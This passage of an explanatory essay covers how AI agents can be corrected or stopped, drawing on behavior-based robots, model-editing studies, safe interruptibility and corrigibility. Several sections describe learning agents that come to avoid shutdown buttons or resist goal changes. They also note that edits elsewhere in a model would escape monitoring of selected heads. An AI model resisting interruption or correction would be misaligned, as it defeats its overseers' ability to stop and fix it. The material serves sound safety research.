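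The distinction also affects how dangerous a failure is. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can be worse than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. This applies more to the CoinRun agent's kind of failure than to the ants', which kills the ants but doesn't direct the colony's abilities toward another end. A reflex that serves the wrong end is therefore a bigger concern when the rest of the agent still works well enough to help it.

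## How can an agent be corrected when it has no goal to edit?

Connell admits in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* that Herbert "can not be told what to do." A person who wanted Shakey to turn on a light instead of gathering boxes could type a new formula, but Herbert has nowhere to type one. A version of Herbert that delivered mail would, in Connell's view, be a different robot. Most corrections are smaller than a change of job, because owners usually want a robot to keep doing its job but stop doing some unwanted part of it.

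### Four ways to protect a full can

Suppose people in the office complain that Herbert takes drinks they haven't finished. An engineer might fix a planner by adding a term to its goal formula that requires the can to be empty. For Herbert, the engineer has to decide which of more than 40 modules to change. The robot also needs a way to tell full cans from empty ones, since its scanner and hand sensors respond to shape and position. The engineer could put a gauge in the arm that weighs whatever the hand is holding. An empty aluminum can weighs about 15 grams and a full one about 380, so a threshold of 100 grams would protect any can that is at least a quarter full.

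The simplest repair is to change a trigger. A closed hand normally triggers the modules that pull the arm back, and the engineer could make them also require a weight below 100 grams. Herbert would then stop carrying off full cans, but it would presumably stand at the desk gripping one, because nothing would make it let go. If the engineer adds a rule that opens the hand around a heavy object, the can still interrupts the beam between the fingers, so the grasp reflex closes the hand again and Herbert would squeeze and release the can repeatedly.

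The engineer could instead add a module that overrides the grasp reflex, opens the hand and lifts the arm clear. But the module has to keep sending messages to stay in control, and the weight reading drops to zero as soon as the hand opens. If the module responded only to the current reading, its messages would stop and the reflex would grab the can again almost at once, so it needs a timer. Even with a timer, the can finder would detect a can on the desk and line up the arm for another try. To avoid this, Herbert would have to remember that it had already tried this can, but Connell wanted to find out how much a robot could do with stateless modules, which keep no record of the past.

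An engineer can get around the lack of memory by switching off a group of behaviors. A heavy reading could disable the can finder and the arm for two minutes while the wall-following modules take Herbert to another room. The engineer needs a complete list of the modules to disable but doesn't need to understand how they work. If the list omits the arm, the arm will reach out whenever the wheels stop. If it omits the can finder, Herbert will drive up to a can and wait with its arm at rest. The can finder triggers the arm by stopping the wheels, so a wiring diagram wouldn't show that these two parts belong together.

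People could also change Herbert's surroundings instead of Herbert, for example by keeping unfinished drinks in wide foam holders that the scanner doesn't register as cans.

| Repair | What someone must know | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the trigger for pulling back the arm | Which cue starts each step, and what happens if a step is missing | Herbert gets stuck holding the can |
| Override the grasp reflex | Which command to block, and for how long | Herbert keeps returning to the same can |
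| Switch off the can finder and arm for two minutes | Every module involved in collecting | A forgotten module acts alone, and Herbert passes empty cans |
| Put full cans in holders | What the can finder responds to | A visitor doesn't use a holder |

An engineer would probably combine the override with the temporary switch-off, since one frees the can and the other gets the robot away from it. Neither repair gives Herbert the goal of collecting only empty cans. They prevent one kind of failure, and the engineer would have to run the robot again to look for others.

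### Why one ability is hard to switch off

Connell also recognized that in a network of suppressing wires, an engineer can't always switch off one competence separately, because commands share wires on their way to the motors. Suppose three modules drive Herbert's wheels. Approaching cans takes priority over following walls, and avoiding obstacles takes priority over both.

```
follow walls ─────┐
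                  ├── wire 1 ──┐
approach cans ────┘            ├── wire 2 ── wheels
avoid obstacles ───────────────┘
```

Blocking wire 1 keeps Herbert from approaching cans, but it also stops wall following. Blocking wire 2 stops everything. To stop only the approach to cans, the engineer has to block the can-approaching module's output before it reaches wire 1.

Silencing one module is easy, but a competence usually consists of several modules with different priorities, mixed with modules that do other jobs. If n modules each have one output and the network joins their commands two at a time, there are n − 1 junctions, each with one output wire. That makes 2n − 1 wires to block, but there are 2^n − 1 possible groups of modules. With three modules, five of the seven groups can be silenced by blocking a single wire. With 15 modules, the number that controlled Herbert's arm, only 29 of the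 32,767 groups can.

Several blocks together can disable any group of modules, but whoever adds them has to know which modules are in the group. Some modules may belong to more than one competence. If the same wall-following modules help Herbert search for cans and find its way home, blocking them disrupts both, unless the block depends on whether the hand is holding something.

### Schedulers, urgencies and training

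A shared scheduler is easier to adjust. BB1 kept its control plan on a blackboard, where an engineer could post a decision to give a certain kind of action a low rating, which would affect every specialist at once. But a low rating only delays an action, which may still run when nothing better is waiting. If the fault is in the test that accepts a solution, the program may still reach the same wrong answer through different steps after the order of work changes.

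Lowering the urgency of a Copycat codelet also makes an unwanted action less likely without ruling it out. Suppose a codelet has probability p of being the next to run, and the program makes n such choices:

chance that it runs at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent and n is 500, the chance is 99.3 percent. Cutting p to 0.1 percent still leaves a 39 percent chance. Removing the codelet would reduce the chance to zero, but other codelets might do the same job.

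Retraining a neural network requires no knowledge of what its parts do, but it does require situations in which pursuing the right end and pursuing the wrong one call for different behavior. Minimax-regret training can search for these situations automatically. Retraining can change any of the network's weights, so it may also alter other behavior. Steering, which changes the network's activity while it runs, is easier to undo. Changing one number was often enough to redirect the maze network, but the researchers had to choose which number to change. Experiments on language models suggest that where a network stores something is a poor guide to where to make the edit.

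### Where a fact is and where to change it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied stored facts rather than goals. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. To find where the model held each fact, they used a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activity.
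2. Run it again with random noise added to the name of the subject. In this example, the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 percent to 0.1 percent.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activity in a few neighboring layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If most of it returns, those layers carry the fact. Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of a chosen layer so that the model would give a specified false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

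edit score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Knowing which layer tracing had linked to a fact barely helped predict how well an edit to that layer would work. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

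These figures partly reflect how well the editing method worked. Its average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict within most layers. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. Information builds up as it passes through the layers, so an edit in one place can override what other layers contribute. Herbert's repairs are similar. Overriding the hand protects a full can, although the can finder picks out cans. Hase and colleagues caution that they tested only short English statements of fact on two models, and that larger models might behave differently.

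### Almost any place will do

A tendency to tell the truth is closer to a goal than a single fact is. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to change this tendency in the language model Alpaca-7B. The model has 1,024 attention heads, which are the units that carry information between words. They used 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and scored the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness.

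An earlier method used probes to find the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, then added a fixed pattern to that activity. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, editing the selected heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones. Most researchers would have taken that as good evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training the edit to make true answers more likely than false ones. Training edits at only the selected heads made the model about as truthful and informative as training them across all the heads, but 16 random heads often worked just as well. The earlier difference seems to have come from how the fixed pattern was calculated. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found 5 that each worked as well as training across all the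 heads. None of the 5 had stood out in the probe test. If the same share held for the whole model, about 200 heads would each be enough on their own.

This weakens the test for locating a goal. About 200 heads might pass it for truthfulness, and it would be odd to say that the model's truthfulness was located in each one. Even a thermostat has this problem, because someone can warm a room by turning up the dial or by making the sensor read four degrees too low. A successful edit shows that a place can control the behavior, but it may have added a new tendency instead of changing a stored one. Researchers therefore need to compare the edit with the best edits at other places.

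This result is more encouraging for correcting an agent than for monitoring one. A correction may work even if the search for the goal fails. But Wang and Veitch point out that a change in a completely unrelated part of the model can alter the behavior, so watching the selected heads would not reveal it.

### Stopping a robot that learns

An operator can stop an agent without knowing its goals. Herbert's modules never learned, so a switch that cut power to the motors would have worked the same way every time. But an agent that learns from rewards may change its behavior to avoid the switch.

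*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, and it gets no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to protect it from the rain.

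Their solution begins by treating the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy instead of an event in its surroundings. When the operator presses the button, the robot itself carries out a different action, such as driving indoors. Whether it learns to avoid this depends on its learning rule. Two common rules keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After an action earns reward r and leads to situation s′, they update the table as follows:

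```
Q-learning:  Q(s,a) moves toward  r + γ × (highest value of any action in s′)
Sarsa:       Q(s,a) moves toward  r + γ × (value of the action actually taken in s′)
```

γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each task ends after one box. Going outside earns no immediate reward, but once the robot is there, carrying a box is worth 1 and driving back without one is worth 0. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, however often the operator intervenes. Sarsa averages over what the robot actually does, so it values going outside at 0.45 if the operator intervenes half the time. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going outside while the Sarsa robot stays in.

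Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, and they modify Sarsa so that it does too. The conditions include:

- The environment has finitely many situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
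- The agent keeps trying every action in every situation, although it does so less and less often.
- The agent doesn't always obey the button at first, but the probability that it obeys rises toward 1.

Without the last condition, an operator who always intervened in the same place could prevent the agent from ever learning what to do there. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets the probability of obeying at step t to 1 − c / log(t), where c is between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the agent obeys about 86 percent of the time after a thousand steps and 93 percent after a million, which few people would accept in a stop button. A smaller c makes the agent obey more reliably but explore more slowly. This schedule is designed for an operator who might try to interrupt at every step, so one that approaches full obedience faster may be enough in practice.

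The theory also assumes that the reward is already correct. After an interruption, the agent goes back to pursuing the same reward, so if that reward is wrong, someone still has to change it. Safe interruptibility keeps the agent from learning to avoid the person who makes the change. One drawback is that the Q-learning robot keeps going out in the rain, and someone has to keep sending it back.

### Two cars and a passenger who dares not brake

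Interrupting one learner can also change what another one learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each earns a reward for reaching its destination quickly and loses a little for getting too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because the penalty is smaller than the benefit of going faster.

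Adam's brake still works, but he can't safely slow down for snow. Bob never interrupted his own car, which learned the behavior that makes braking unsafe entirely from what happened to Adam's. Giving each car a learning rule that is safe for a single agent would not solve the problem.

With several learners, the best behavior for each depends on what the others do, and many learning methods never settle on the best behavior. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore use a definition of safe interruptibility that doesn't require the agents to learn the best behavior. It requires that interruptions not stop the agents from exploring every combination of situation and actions. It also requires that, given the situation, the actions and the agents' current value estimates, the way those estimates change not depend on how likely interruptions are.

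Q-learning with enough exploration meets the definition if every agent can see what all the others do, but not if each sees only its own actions, even in very simple games with one situation. In that case, an agent can't tell whether a poor result came from its own choice or from somebody interrupting another agent, so it learns to respond to the interrupted behavior. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents can avoid this problem if they can detect interruptions and discard the experiences affected by them.

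A robot like Herbert would face a similar difficulty if its modules learned separately. If an operator repeatedly stopped the hand, the modules that drive the base might learn that approaching cans isn't worthwhile, even though nobody had interrupted those modules. A shared signal that marked interruptions would let them ignore those experiences, but Herbert's modules had no wires between them that could carry such a signal.

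### Does an agent need a stored goal to resist correction?

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues argued that goal-driven agents would by default have a reason to resist correction. In their argument, an agent predicts that if someone changes its goal, it will work toward something else, so its present goal will probably go unachieved. If it judges this outcome by its present goal, as it judges everything else, it will prefer to prevent the change, even if it has no fear of being altered and no separate wish to survive.

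Corrigibility is the problem of building agents that don't resist correction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) describes safe interruptibility as a new approach to this problem. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an ideal agent, which learns to act optimally in any environment that a deterministic program could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. This is a counterexample to the claim that a very capable agent must resist being shut down, but the proof applies to an agent deliberately designed to learn as if interruptions would never happen again.

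A stored goal alone doesn't produce resistance to correction either. STRIPS had one, but its operators described pushing boxes and going through doors, not people replacing goal formulas. It couldn't predict the correction, so it couldn't plan against it. The argument by Soares and colleagues requires a goal, a model of the world that includes the correction, and a process that uses both to choose actions. Herbert and the snail had no such process.

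An agent with no central goal representation may still oppose correction. With only its lowest layer running, the robot Allen would have retreated from an engineer who walked up to switch it off, just as it did from everyone else. An agent that reaches its end despite disturbances may compensate for a repair as it would for any other disturbance. For example, a robot that rights itself when tipped over will do so even if the person tipping it was trying to reach its off switch. If several modules can each get a robot to the same place, disabling one may change very little.

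This kind of resistance is limited to the disturbances that the modules respond to. Allen would have fled from an engineer on foot but done nothing about a radio signal that cut its power. An agent that could predict the signal's effect might try to block it. Scott Alexander's blue-minimizing robot similarly did nothing to stop someone from putting a lens over its camera.

An agent can learn to resist correction in more situations without gaining a stored goal. The Sarsa robot in the warehouse has a table of numbers for situations and actions, none of which represents the operator or the button. It stays indoors because going out has earned less reward. Someone watching might never notice that it was avoiding interruption, since staying indoors gives the operator no reason to press the button. Bob's car can likewise make Adam afraid to brake without representing what he is thinking.

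An explicit goal also makes it possible to compensate an agent for being corrected. Orseau and Armstrong describe an earlier proposal by Armstrong to give an agent a compensating reward when it is interrupted. Soares and colleagues used this proposal to make many kinds of agents indifferent to a future change in their goals. If an agent expects to score 10 under its present goal and only 4 after the change, an extra reward of 6 at the moment of the change removes its reason to prevent the change. Herbert and Allen have no score to add to. An engineer who wants to be able to stop them has to find every module that might interfere with stopping them, or put the switch on the last wire before the motors, where no module can override it.
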